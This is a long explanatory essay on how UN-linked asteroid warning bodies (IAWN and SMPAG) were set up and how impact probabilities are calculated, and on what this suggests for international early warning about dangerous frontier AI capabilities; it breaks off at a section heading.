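# What planetary defense governance suggests for international early warning on dangerous AI

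## What are asteroid warning and AI early warning?

Planetary defense is the work of finding asteroids and comets that could hit Earth, warning people at risk and, where time allows, pushing the object off course. Two bodies endorsed by the United Nations have coordinated this work since 2014, and their system produced its first real warning in January 2025. AI early warning is a newer and much less defined idea. It aims to tell governments, while they can still act, that an AI system has become able to do grave harm. A few jurisdictions now require AI developers to report some of what they find, but the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assessed 24 countries, found especially clear gaps in incident reporting and in the exchange of risk information across borders. AI governance may be able to use parts of the asteroid system, which already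 has rules, channels and a short track record.

### Near-Earth objects and the bodies that watch them

A near-Earth object (NEO) is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's orbit. Astronomers have found more than 39,000 of them since the 1990s, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, an overview of the hazard and its governance.

The damage an asteroid can do rises steeply with its size. An object about 20 m across, like the one over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, usually explodes in the atmosphere, but the blast can still shatter windows and injure people. An object of about 50 m or more could destroy a city. The usual example is the Tunguska explosion of 1908, which flattened 2,000 square kilometers of thinly populated Siberian forest. Researchers often put the Tunguska object at about 50 m, while the Global Challenges Foundation puts it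 nearer 140 m. Nobody measured it before it arrived. An asteroid between 140 m and 1 km could devastate a region or a continent, and one above 1 km could alter the global climate and threaten civilization.

Astronomers have found 878 asteroids larger than 1 km, which they estimate to be more than 96 percent of all asteroids that size. Vast numbers of smaller ones remain undiscovered, and those are the more likely near-term threat.

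For each object, astronomers calculate an impact probability, the chance that it will hit Earth on a given date, based on the observations so far. They also calculate a risk corridor, the strip of Earth's surface along which it would fall if it did hit. The corridor matters a great deal because the same object could land in an ocean or on a city.

Four bodies share the international work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a voluntary network of observatories and institutes that finds and tracks NEOs and issues impact warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) is a forum of space agencies that studies and recommends missions against a threatening object. It had 20 members and six observers in October 2025. Both report to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) serves as SMPAG's secretariat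 and passes IAWN's warnings to all member states, including those that cannot track asteroids themselves.

### Frontier AI and the dangers people want warning of

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's wider definition also includes specialized models and the software agents and robots built on them. It sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power because the frontier keeps moving.

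Developers train an AI model on very large amounts of data rather than writing out its abilities as instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Developers therefore have to test a finished model to learn what it can do.

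Such a test is called an evaluation. It may be a set of problems, an attempt by experts to coax dangerous behavior out of the model, or an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a state has said it will act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the AI company Anthropic's definition, under which reaching a threshold signals that risk has risen meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that the company needs stronger ones. One threshold it quotes is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and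 use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Developers have changed their conduct most visibly in response to the danger of biological misuse. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their cyber operations, so an early warning about cyber misuse can only concern the next increase in AI's abilities.

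Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as autonomous operation.

The remaining danger is AI that speeds up its own development. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, urges them to pay particular attention to the automation of AI research. Bengio and colleagues also list it among the ways AI progress could accelerate dramatically. Faster progress would shorten lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the harm it warns of, for biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control alike.

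### Four functions of a warning system

Any warning system has to detect a hazard, compare its measurements with a threshold, notify the people who need to know, and decide on a response.

Observatories detect an asteroid, and astronomers calculate the probability that it will hit Earth. They compare the result with an action threshold, a value agreed in advance at which a named body must warn, prepare or plan. For example, SMPAG starts to assess space missions when an object is larger than 50 m and has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth within the next 50 years. Notification is a formal notice, sent through an agreed channel to named recipients, that an action threshold has been crossed. For asteroids, IAWN notifies the member states through UNOOSA. SMPAG can then recommend a mission, but states decide whether to carry it out.

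AI policy has a rougher version of the same steps. An evaluation detects a capability, and the developer compares the result with its own threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats notice to regulators as a kind of early warning, because it gives them time to prepare before a model reaches a dangerous level. The response might be tighter security or a pause in deployment.

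*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes thresholds as the "if" and the measures they trigger as the "then". This lets a state decide in advance who will act, and with what authority and resources, without having to predict when a model will cross a threshold. But the paper also notes that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

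It is useful to distinguish these functions because each can fail separately. A company may run an excellent evaluation and tell nobody the result. *The Closing Window* warns that, without visibility into AI development, a catastrophically dangerous model could reach the public before officials knew it existed. Notification and response also need different thresholds. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical government-led project, argues that the capability level that staff must report should be well below the level that would trigger a pause. The asteroid rules have a similar gap. IAWN's warnings cover objects from 10 m upward, but SMPAG plans missions only for those above 50 m, so a state can receive a warning about an object that nobody intends to deflect.

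Questions about the functions also arise in AI policy without reference to asteroids. *Question 9*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), asks what the warning signs of each catastrophic risk are and who should monitor for them.

### Earlier attempts to borrow from asteroid practice

The few people who have applied ideas from asteroid warning to AI have mostly focused on the Torino scale. This color-coded scale rates a potential impact from 0 to 10 by its likelihood and consequences. The International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. NASA describes it as primarily a tool for public communication and notes that it does not account for the time left before impact.

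In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017; published in *Futures* in 2018), Turchin and Denkenberger proposed a six-color scale for catastrophes of every kind. They distrusted bare probabilities because human extinction has no observed frequency, and because experts contradict one another about technological risks and have little hard data. They thought very wide bands would absorb much of this uncertainty, and they tied each color to a level of government action that Tonn and a colleague had already proposed.

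| Color | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Example | Matching level of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant | Do nothing |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid of the size that ended the dinosaurs | Minor tax incentives and deployment programs |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major programs and public investment |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
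| Red | 10–100% | Failure to control AI | Rationing and major command-and-control regulation |
| Purple | Imminent | World war about to begin | Extreme war footing |

The red rating for AI is less of a measurement than it appears in the table. Turchin and Denkenberger allow experts to agree on a color when the probability is unknown, and give AI as their example. In a second chart, which sorts risks by both probability and the size of the catastrophe, they place non-aligned AI in the row for a probability of 1 to 10 percent.

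Turchin and Denkenberger's color scale also differs from the Torino scale in what it rates. Astronomers assign a Torino value to one object and revise it as observations come in, while the color scale rates a whole class of events, so asteroids get one color and AI another. Turchin and Denkenberger do not discuss what this means for warning, but a color for AI in general fairly clearly cannot show that a particular model has become dangerous this month. Wide bands would also be unsuitable for a system with an action threshold. They remark that a 5 percent and a 25 percent chance of impact call for nearly the same preventive action. That may be so, but a body that must act at 1 percent needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1 percent.

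The physicist Tommaso Dorigo proposed a scale for AI threats that stayed closer to the original Torino scale. He published it on Science 2.0, a site for scientists' blogs, soon after signing an open letter that called for a moratorium on AI development. He listed seven threats, including job losses, autonomous weapons and a superintelligence whose goals conflict with humanity's. He gave each one of five grades of likelihood, from below 0.0001 to above 0.5, and one of three grades of severity. Existential threats received an index of 10 if their probability exceeded 0.0001 and 9 if it did not.

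That rule removes most of what makes the Torino scale informative. If the probability of a hostile superintelligence rose from one in a thousand to one in two, its index would stay at 10. On the Torino scale, an asteroid of any size scores 0 if its chance of hitting Earth is effectively zero. Dorigo called his likelihoods "totally arbitrary", said that nobody should allocate resources by them, and offered the exercise as a way to start a discussion.

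Neither case led to much discussion. When Turchin and Denkenberger summarized their scale on the Effective Altruism Forum, the handful of comments dealt mainly with how to classify global warming. A broader comparison by Baum, de Neufville and colleagues (2022), *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks*, also seems to have drawn little attention, with two citations listed in the chapter's entry in a university database. It drew on biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Its lesson from asteroids, as summarized by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), is that policymakers can learn to take seriously a risk that people once laughed at. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed AI and asteroids side by side for the US government, but they assessed the hazards rather than the systems for warning of them. More recent proposals for warning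 systems draw on other fields. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), for example, proposes one for frontier AI in the vocabulary of financial supervision.

The two scales borrowed a way to communicate with the public. They left out the parts that make asteroid warning an institution: the agreed thresholds, the channel through UNOOSA and the division of labor between IAWN and SMPAG.

### How to test an institutional analogy

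The richest literature on institutions that AI governance could borrow concerns nuclear weapons and nuclear power. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She finds that proposals for international AI bodies use precedents such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the civil aviation organization ICAO, the climate panel IPCC and the physics laboratory CERN, but no asteroid body.

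Hatz's central finding is that an analogy can be useful even when the two fields are not closely alike. It can supply concepts, show what is likely to fail, or make a bold proposal respectable because statesmen once took a similar one seriously. Only the direct transfer of a policy or institution requires a close resemblance. Hatz gives no procedure for checking the resemblance, but her distinction suggests identifying the facts that made the original institution work and checking whether each holds in the new case.

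In the debate over an "IAEA for AI", most scholars in the review advise against copying the agency, because nuclear safeguards depend on physical material that inspectors can monitor, while software is intangible and changes quickly. Some of them suggest monitoring advanced computer chips instead, which are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and the release of a trained model's weights has no nuclear parallel. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, cannot be recalled.

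The test should also include political facts. Hatz reports the argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

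The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects more bluntly that proposals modeled on the IPCC or the IAEA call for monitoring before anyone knows whether artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities across the board) is possible. This objection has some force against a body meant to forecast such a system, but much less against warnings about specific abilities that developers already test for, such as helping with a biological weapon.

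Each function of asteroid warning depends on different facts, so its value as a model for AI has to be judged separately. Detection works because orbits follow known physical laws and observatories in different countries can check one another's measurements. Notification is easier because nobody owns an asteroid or profits from concealing it, whereas Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. This difference is a reason not to copy the notification rules unchanged, but it does not settle whether dangerous AI capabilities can be measured.

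Even a good match between asteroid warning and AI early warning would rest on limited evidence. Hatz repeats a warning from historians of the nuclear case that history happened only once, with no control group. The asteroid system has had one real alert since 2014, and further observations showed the object was no threat, so the decision to launch a deflection mission remains untested.

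## How did states come to agree on an asteroid warning system?

States agreed on the asteroid warning system through a UN process that ran from 1999 to 2013. They accepted two voluntary bodies, IAWN for warnings and SMPAG for planning space missions, and dropped a third that would have overseen the response to a threat. Most of the telescopes, databases and experts were already in place, so the agreement mainly connected them to one another and to governments.

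### Surveys and false alarms

In 1998 the US Congress directed NASA to find, within ten years, at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 1 km or more across. NASA and its university and amateur partners reached that goal in 2011, according to *Near-Earth Objects* (2014), a booklet from the Secure World Foundation, which promotes cooperation in space. In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90 percent of objects 140 m or more across by 2020, but NASA missed it. In February 2026 the US delegate told a subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space that more than 11,500 objects in that size range had been discovered, according to the UN's transcript of the session, *Outer Space*. Astronomers expect about 25,000 to exist.

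As astronomers found more asteroids, there were more scares. In March 1998 the Minor Planet Center, the Massachusetts clearing house for asteroid observations from around the world, announced that the asteroid 1997 XF11 would pass very close to Earth in 2028 and that a collision was possible. No one else had checked the risk before the announcement, which made news worldwide. Within about a day, astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had calculated that the chance of impact was effectively zero, and others had found images from 1990 that confirmed a wide miss. The United Nations' *Near-Earth objects, 2012-2013* (2012) describes how, by 2012, the laboratory and an independent group in Pisa, Italy, were both checking serious cases by hand before publishing them.

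Astronomers had improved how they checked impact predictions, but it was still unclear whom they should tell. In December 2004 they calculated a 2.7 percent chance that Apophis, an asteroid about 340 m wide, would hit Earth in 2029, which is above the 1 percent at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) now issues warnings. Further observations ruled out the 2029 impact, but the UN did not have even a draft procedure for such a case until 2009.

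In the meantime, astronomers predicted the impact of a much smaller asteroid. In October 2008 a US survey found 2008 TC3, about 3 m across, 20 hours before it reached the atmosphere over northern Sudan. In the last 12 hours, 27 observers sent in 589 observations. NASA released the predicted time and place six hours ahead, partly through diplomatic channels, and the time was right to within two seconds. Although the astronomers did their work very well, it was up to one country's space agency to start informing other countries.

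### The astronauts' plan and the UN's version

The UN had taken up the subject before Apophis. In 1999 UNISPACE III, a UN conference on outer space in Vienna, called for better international coordination of work on NEOs. COPUOS responded in 2001 by creating the Action Team on Near-Earth Objects, usually called Action Team 14. *Report of the Action Team on Near-Earth Objects* (Camacho, 2013) describes the team as open to any interested country and to nongovernmental bodies. Its mandate was limited to reviewing existing work, looking for gaps and proposing better coordination.

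The work sped up in 2007, when COPUOS's Scientific and Technical Subcommittee set up a working group and expected it to propose international procedures. The Association of Space Explorers, a society of astronauts and cosmonauts, convened its own panel of experts in science, diplomacy, law and disaster management. The panel's 2008 report, *Asteroid Threats: A Call for Global Response*, set out a decision program to help countries organize a coordinated response (Schweickart, 2008, *Decision Program on Asteroid Threat Mitigation*). Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut, chaired the association's committee on near-Earth objects.

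The panel proposed a warning network, a group to plan deflection missions and a group to authorize and oversee them. Action Team 14 kept all three in its December 2011 draft, *Near-Earth objects, 2011-2012* (United Nations, 2011). According to the draft, deflecting an asteroid takes a long time, so states may have to start before they know that it will hit. The longer they argue, the fewer options they have, and without an agreed way to decide they could miss the chance to deflect it. The Action Team therefore wanted a UN-sanctioned body to oversee the response, and it urged COPUOS to start discussing the roles of the Security Council and the General Assembly as soon as possible.

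By February 2013 the proposals no longer included an oversight body. Camacho, who chaired the Action Team, recommended three groups to the subcommittee: the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) and an Impact Disaster Planning Advisory Group, which would have brought in the people who run evacuations. At the same session, the working group dropped the disaster planning group, kept the other two and gave IAWN the job of building links with disaster agencies.

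States probably found the oversight body hardest to agree on, since it raised the question of the Security Council's powers. Losing the disaster group may have caused a practical problem. In December 2025, IAWN's *Membership* page still listed the steering committee's seat for contact with emergency managers as unfilled.

Private groups did much of the work. The Association of Space Explorers and the Secure World Foundation organized or sponsored workshops in Mexico City and in Darmstadt, Germany, where specialists discussed the network and the planning group in detail. By the time diplomats had to decide, they had a fully developed proposal to consider.

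### What Chelyabinsk changed

On the morning of 15 February 2013, the Action Team was preparing its final recommendations for the subcommittee. NASA was due to present on an asteroid that would pass within 27,700 km of Earth that afternoon. Then a different, undetected asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,600 people. Camacho, writing later as Sergio Camacho-Lara on the news site Setopati, called the explosion a definite warning and said that it was heeded. The subcommittee accepted the recommendations, and on 11 December 2013 the General Assembly's resolution 68/75 "welcomed with satisfaction" the plan.

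Almost everything in the agreement predates the explosion. COPUOS decided in 2011 to finalize the procedures in 2013. In November 2012, institutions that could form the network held a teleconference and agreed to work toward an international steering group. They found that NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) were already performing many of the proposed functions. The Action Team's report of December 2012 already used IAWN's present name.

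Chelyabinsk's clearest effect was to make people worry about smaller asteroids. The United Nations' *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017), which IAWN and SMPAG submitted with their proposed action thresholds, cites the event as the reason for recommending preparations on the ground for objects as small as 20 m. At its first meeting, IAWN also called for a rapid search of the whole sky for objects of Chelyabinsk's size or larger.

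The explosion surely helped to hold delegates' attention, and it may have eased the plan's passage through the General Assembly. But there is little sign that the plan needed this help, since the recommendations were on schedule and cost the UN nothing. The explosion also did not make states more ambitious. The Action Team's December report already cited the document that contained the final recommendations, so the team had probably dropped the oversight body before Chelyabinsk, and nobody brought it back afterward.

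This is mildly encouraging for AI governance, because it suggests that states can design a warning system without first suffering a disaster. They did have false alarms, though. The UN working group and the astronauts' panel both started about three years after the Apophis scare, and the working group stressed the need to cooperate on refining estimates of that asteroid's orbit (United Nations, 2008). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that a frightening probability can help prompt states to act, as an accident might.

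The process was also slow, taking 14 years from the Vienna conference to resolution 68/75. By comparison, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within months of Chernobyl. Astronomers could wait because the danger from asteroids was not growing, but AI's abilities may change greatly during a single round of negotiations.

### A network without a treaty

IAWN's steering committee first met in January 2014 at the Minor Planet Center, and SMPAG first met a month later at ESA's operations center in Darmstadt, both within two months of the resolution. The United Nations' *Report by the Chair of the Action Team on Near-Earth Objects* (2014) lists 13 participating agencies and countries at the SMPAG meeting, including the United States, Russia, Japan, Mexico and Ghana. COPUOS later dissolved Action Team 14 once its work was complete, according to the Spaceguard Centre's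 *UN Completes Planning Phase*.

IAWN is based on a short document, the *Statement of Intent for Participation in the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2025), which creates no legal duties toward other members. It describes IAWN as a partnership of scientific institutions, observatories and "other interested parties". To join, an applicant signs a statement that it understands its role and describes its equipment and skills in no more than a page. The steering committee then votes on the application. An observatory that measures asteroid positions also needs a station code from the Minor Planet Center. IAWN was created because of a UN recommendation but operates independently of the UN, as SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* explains.

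SMPAG is closer to governments because its members are mostly national space agencies. It agreed on its terms of reference by consensus in 2014, and in December 2016 the General Assembly made UNOOSA SMPAG's permanent secretariat. Both bodies report every year to the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee, so states can question them, but the subcommittee does not run them.

The Action Team's 2011 draft suggested that SMPAG's chair rotate among spacefaring nations. In practice, ESA became interim chair in 2014, and its current term runs through 2027. NASA coordinates IAWN.

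### Who belongs and who pays

IAWN had eight signatories in February 2017 and 35 in October 2021. Fast (2025), in *International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) Update*, counted 61 from 28 countries in February 2025, just after the first real alert. The total reached 81 by October and 88 by December. IAWN gained about as many signatories in those ten months as in the previous three years. The alert may well have prompted some of them to join, although preparations for Apophis's close but harmless pass in 2029 were also attracting interest.

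The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many states take part. The first member listed is an individual, Peter Birtwhistle of West Berkshire, England, and the second is China's national space agency. Many of the newer signatories are small observatories, a large share of them in Italy. No African institution is on the list.

IAWN has also begun to limit who can take part, out of concern for quality. According to its *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2026), the committee decided in February 2026 that applicants should generally have to demonstrate a substantial contribution. After many non-astronomers showed interest in a campaign on an interstellar comet, it also restricted future observing campaigns to members and their affiliates, with exceptions for useful experts.

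SMPAG has grown more slowly, from 15 agencies in February 2017 to 20 members in October 2025, when Spain joined. China's agency joined between those dates. India has said it intends to join once it completes its internal procedures, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

Members pay for their own work, with each observatory covering its operating costs. The UN accepted the plan on condition that it cost the regular UN budget nothing. The United States pays for much of the most important work. In the decade before 2012, NASA funded five search teams with nine survey telescopes and supported the Minor Planet Center. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, still describe the most significant surveys as NASA-funded. ESA supports follow-up observations, the calculation service in Pisa and several European databases.

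This leaves very little money for shared tasks. In *Asteroid Impact Threat*, the space journalist Leonard David reported on a 2014 workshop that urged IAWN to hire a full-time communications officer and a webmaster, and to get a website as soon as possible. SMPAG's *Summary of the 17th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2021) records that the coordinator of its legal group asked for funds to continue the work. In February 2026, organizers of the UN's 2029 International Year of Asteroid Awareness and Planetary Defense were looking for someone to provide or pay for roughly half a staff position.

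### Why agreement was easy

Nobody causes an asteroid, so warning others about one doesn't mean blaming anyone or threatening anyone's industry. The Action Team stressed that an impact could harm any country, including those with no space program. Observers were also used to sharing data. The Minor Planet Center had collected measurements from around the world since 1978, and it usually published NEO observations free of charge within 24 hours. States could support IAWN without revealing secrets, passing laws or buying telescopes.

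These facts probably explain why the arrangement has lasted among rivals. At the February 2026 session, delegates from the United States, China and Iran all spoke in favor of IAWN and SMPAG. When the Chinese delegate used part of his statement to answer American criticism of China's sanctions policy, the US delegate asked everyone to return to the agenda because the asteroid experts were in the room.

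AI governance cannot count on the same ease, because developers have commercial reasons to keep what they learn about their models private.

### What stayed weak

The system depends heavily on two agencies. If NASA cut its surveys, no IAWN rule would oblige anyone to replace them, and the other members' telescopes could make up only part of the loss. At SMPAG's October 2025 meeting, NASA took part only through recorded presentations, including the one on IAWN's work. The meeting went ahead without trouble, but responding to a real threat would require NASA to participate directly.

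States outside the two bodies receive warnings through UNOOSA but have little part in producing them. In 2026, Iran's delegate complained of a technological gap between the leading space powers and developing countries. He wanted unrestricted access to data, which is largely the practice already. He also wanted all tracking and deflection to take place under UN oversight, a stronger form of the oversight that states left out in 2013.

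IAWN cannot compel a member to observe an asteroid or share a measurement, and SMPAG cannot compel an agency to launch a spacecraft. This lack of enforcement has mattered less for detection than one might expect, because anyone with a good enough telescope can see an asteroid, and one observatory's silence would rarely hide it for long. Camacho-Lara considers the technical side well coordinated and sees the serious gap in decision-making, where he finds no clear process for governments to authorize a mission.

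### The case for a stronger institution, and for a light one

*Building Planetary Defense Governance*, a policy paper from the Institute of International Relations in Prague, argues that the voluntary system will not last, because astronomers want to make discoveries while planetary defense requires tracking known asteroids for generations. It therefore proposes a dedicated public institution with stable funding, preferably built on IAWN. It also quotes a scientist's complaint that countries without space programs depend on a phone call to NASA to find out whether they will get help.

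The paper's larger proposal is a treaty among a few willing states, modeled loosely on NATO. Members would contribute what they could and commit to defending every country, whether or not it had joined. Shared oversight would reassure others about deflection technology, which could have military uses. The paper finds some political support for this. Of 25 countries whose space strategies touched on planetary defense, 20 considered taking part worthwhile for global security. That doesn't mean they are willing to sign a treaty or pay for a standby fleet. Byers and Boley point out that political leaders give the subject low priority because a major impact in their lifetimes is so unlikely.

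The light design has had fewer advocates in print. Johnson and Koschny (2013), in *Recommendations of the Action Team on NEOs for an International Response*, made the practical case for it on behalf of NASA and ESA, which already had experts and equipment. The design's record is a better argument. Its two bodies were meeting within two months of the General Assembly's resolution, with no ratification to wait for. IAWN could admit amateurs as easily as space agencies, and China, Russia and the United States could all take part in both bodies without settling who would command a deflection mission. Negotiating a treaty would have meant confronting that question, and might have delayed the warning network for years.

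The light design looks like the right choice for issuing warnings, and it worked when the first alert came in 2025. The critics have a stronger case on funding, since goodwill does not guarantee that anyone will still pay for the surveys in 50 years. They are also right that a promise to help a threatened country would need firmer backing than a statement of intent.

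## How does a telescope sighting become an impact probability?

A survey telescope spots a moving point of light, the Minor Planet Center collects the measurements, and other observatories make follow-up observations. Three centers then separately calculate the object's orbit and the chance that it will hit Earth. Software can produce a first estimate within minutes, but astronomers may need weeks of further observations to determine whether the object is a threat.

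### From a moving dot to a candidate

Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times a night. An asteroid shifts slightly against the background stars from one image to the next. Software picks out the shifting points and links them into a short track. At this stage nobody knows how far away the object is, so a faint dot could be a small asteroid nearby or a large one much farther off.

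The survey sends the times and positions to the Minor Planet Center. The center's *Newsletter* (2025) for December reports that it received 47.4 million observations that year. The center published about 46.9 million of them or filed them as isolated tracks, and deleted the rest because of poor quality and other problems.

Most tracks belong to asteroids that astronomers already know. For the others, a program called digest2 scores how likely each track is to come from an NEO, and those with high scores go on the NEO Confirmation Page, a public list of candidates that need more observations. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) tested this filter on real candidates. A cutoff score of 65 caught 98.4 percent of the true NEOs, but about 32 percent of the objects above the cutoff were not NEOs. That seems a sensible cutoff, since a missed asteroid may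 fade from view before anyone sees it again, and checking a false candidate wastes some telescope time.

Follow-up has to be quick for the same reason. A survey at Piszkéstető in Hungary, which mostly finds objects between about 6 and 56 m across, had discovered 289 NEOs by July 2025. According to *NEO and imminent impactor discoveries from Hungary* (2025), astronomers confirmed 97 percent of them because the survey re-observes its own finds immediately.

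A case from May 2026 shows how quickly an alert can go out and how follow-up can fail. Two robotic telescope stations run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported a fast-moving object about a meter across. Meerkat, ESA's automatic system for imminent impacts, alerted its subscribers two minutes after the observations appeared on the confirmation page. It calculated an impact probability above 99 percent and a line of possible impact points between the Indian and Pacific Oceans from only six observations. The predicted impact was about two and a half hours after the alert, and bad weather kept other observatories from seeing the object before then.

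Shortly afterward, astronomers found the object in archived images from another survey, and the Minor Planet Center named it 2026 JN4. ESA's *Newsletter June 2026* (2026) left it off the agency's list of past impactors because no sensor had independently recorded its entry into the atmosphere. ESA's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026) accepted the impact after a new analysis of the discovery data and at least one credible report from the ground.

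### Fitting the orbit

Six numbers define an orbit around the Sun and the object's place on it. Astronomers find the six that best match the measured positions, then examine the residuals. These are the differences between where telescopes saw the object and where the fitted orbit predicts it should have been. A large residual may indicate a bad measurement, and a consistent pattern of residuals may indicate that an observatory's measurements are biased. In 2026 ESA released tools that let anyone inspect residuals by asteroid or observatory.

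After a few nights of observations, many slightly different orbits still fit the data. The asteroid's possible positions form a long, extremely thin region, because a small error in the estimated time it takes to circle the Sun moves its predicted position farther ahead or behind with every lap but hardly changes the predicted path. For example, when astronomers traced asteroid 2024 YR4 back to one night in September 2016, its possible positions covered a strip of sky slightly longer than the full Moon's width and more than 8,000 times as long as it was wide.

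To calculate an impact probability, monitoring software typically draws several thousand "virtual asteroids" from this region, each with an orbit that fits the observations. It computes their paths up to 100 years ahead under the gravity of the Sun and planets and checks for collisions. A virtual impactor is a connected group of possible orbits that ends in a collision. The impact probability is the chance that the real asteroid's orbit belongs to such a group.

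### Three centers and one set of data

JPL hosts NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS), which runs a system called Sentry-II. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre in Frascati, Italy, runs Aegis. The third center, the Near-Earth Objects Dynamic Site (NEODyS), began in Pisa and runs CLOMON-2. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) of its February steering committee meeting lists these three centers and the Minor Planet Center as the network's official contact points for orbit analysis.

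The cross-checks that JPL and Pisa were making by 2012 now involve all three centers. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) describes how, during the alert over 2024 YR4, the centers exchanged orbits, compared their uncertainty regions and discussed at length how much weight to give doubtful measurements. Their methods differed somewhat, but their results agreed closely. Staff of the centers helped write the paper, so this is partly a judgment on their own work, although anyone can compare the probabilities the centers publish.

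The comparison is also one of the few ways to find out whether a system is missing possible impacts. Del Vigna (2018), in *Completeness of Impact Monitoring*, points out that there is no practical way to produce a complete list of virtual impactors to check a system against. Pisa's researchers therefore compared their results with JPL's and checked whether the number of virtual impactors rose as expected at lower probabilities.

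*A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (2021) tested JPL's replacement for its original Sentry software on every known near-Earth asteroid. The new system found 1,214 asteroids with at least one possible impact in the next century, compared with 1,134 for the old system. But both systems reported the same number of impact dates with a probability above about 1 in 2.5 million, which is thousands of times lower than IAWN's 1 percent threshold.

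Outsiders can build such systems too. *NEOForCE* (2025) describes a new one, which its developers tested against Sentry-II on five asteroids with many possible impacts.

But all of these calculations start from largely the same observations, so a biased measurement could skew every center's results in the same direction. The centers' discussions about doubtful data therefore matter as much as their independent software, which can expose mistakes in the mathematics.

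On 16 November 2026, ESA (2026) listed 43,112 known near-Earth asteroids, 2,215 of them with a calculated impact probability above zero. These probabilities are usually tiny. In July an asteroid with about a 1 in 120,000 chance of impact entered the top ten of ESA's list, which ranks objects on the Palermo scale, a technical measure of risk. Most entries reflect a lack of data. In April 2020 JPL's list had 1,004 entries, and astronomers had followed 97 percent of them for less than 47 days, according to *Dozens of virtual impactor orbits eliminated* (2020). Del Vigna writes that the main purpose of impact monitoring is to get observers to look again, so they can confirm a risk or, more likely, dismiss it.

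### Why the probability often rises before it falls to zero

Suppose that an asteroid's possible positions on the day of a predicted impact are spread evenly over a line 1,000,000 km long, and that Earth, which is 12,700 km across, lies on that line. The impact probability is the share of the line that Earth covers:

12,700 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3 percent.

New observations then shrink the line to 400,000 km. If Earth is still on it, Earth now covers a larger share:

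12,700 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 3.2 percent.

The asteroid hasn't changed course; astronomers have ruled out 600,000 km of positions, all of them misses. Further observations might shrink the line to 100,000 km. The probability is then about 13 percent if Earth is still on the line, and zero if it isn't. If the asteroid is going to hit, more observations will keep raising the probability toward 100 percent.

A rise in the impact probability does not mean that it will probably keep rising. In the example, there was about a 40 percent chance that Earth would still be on the line after it shrank to 400,000 km, which would raise the probability to 3.2 percent, and a 60 percent chance that it would not, which would lower it to zero. The weighted average is 0.4 × 3.2 percent + 0.6 × 0, or about 1.3 percent, which is the original probability. If astronomers expected the probability to go up on average, they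 should already have published a higher one.

The public mostly hears about asteroids whose possible paths continue to include an Earth impact for a while. Many others are ruled out early. For example, the impact probability for 2025 FA22, an asteroid roughly a hundred meters across, reached 1 in 8,300 before observers ruled out an impact. By contrast, the probability for 2024 YR4 rose from 1.3 percent in late January 2025 to about 3 percent on 18 February, then fell almost to zero within a week.

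The example leaves out some complications. In real cases, the possible positions are usually denser near the middle of the line, so the probability also depends on where Earth lies along it. Earth's gravity pulls in some objects that would otherwise narrowly miss.

### Finding an asteroid in old images

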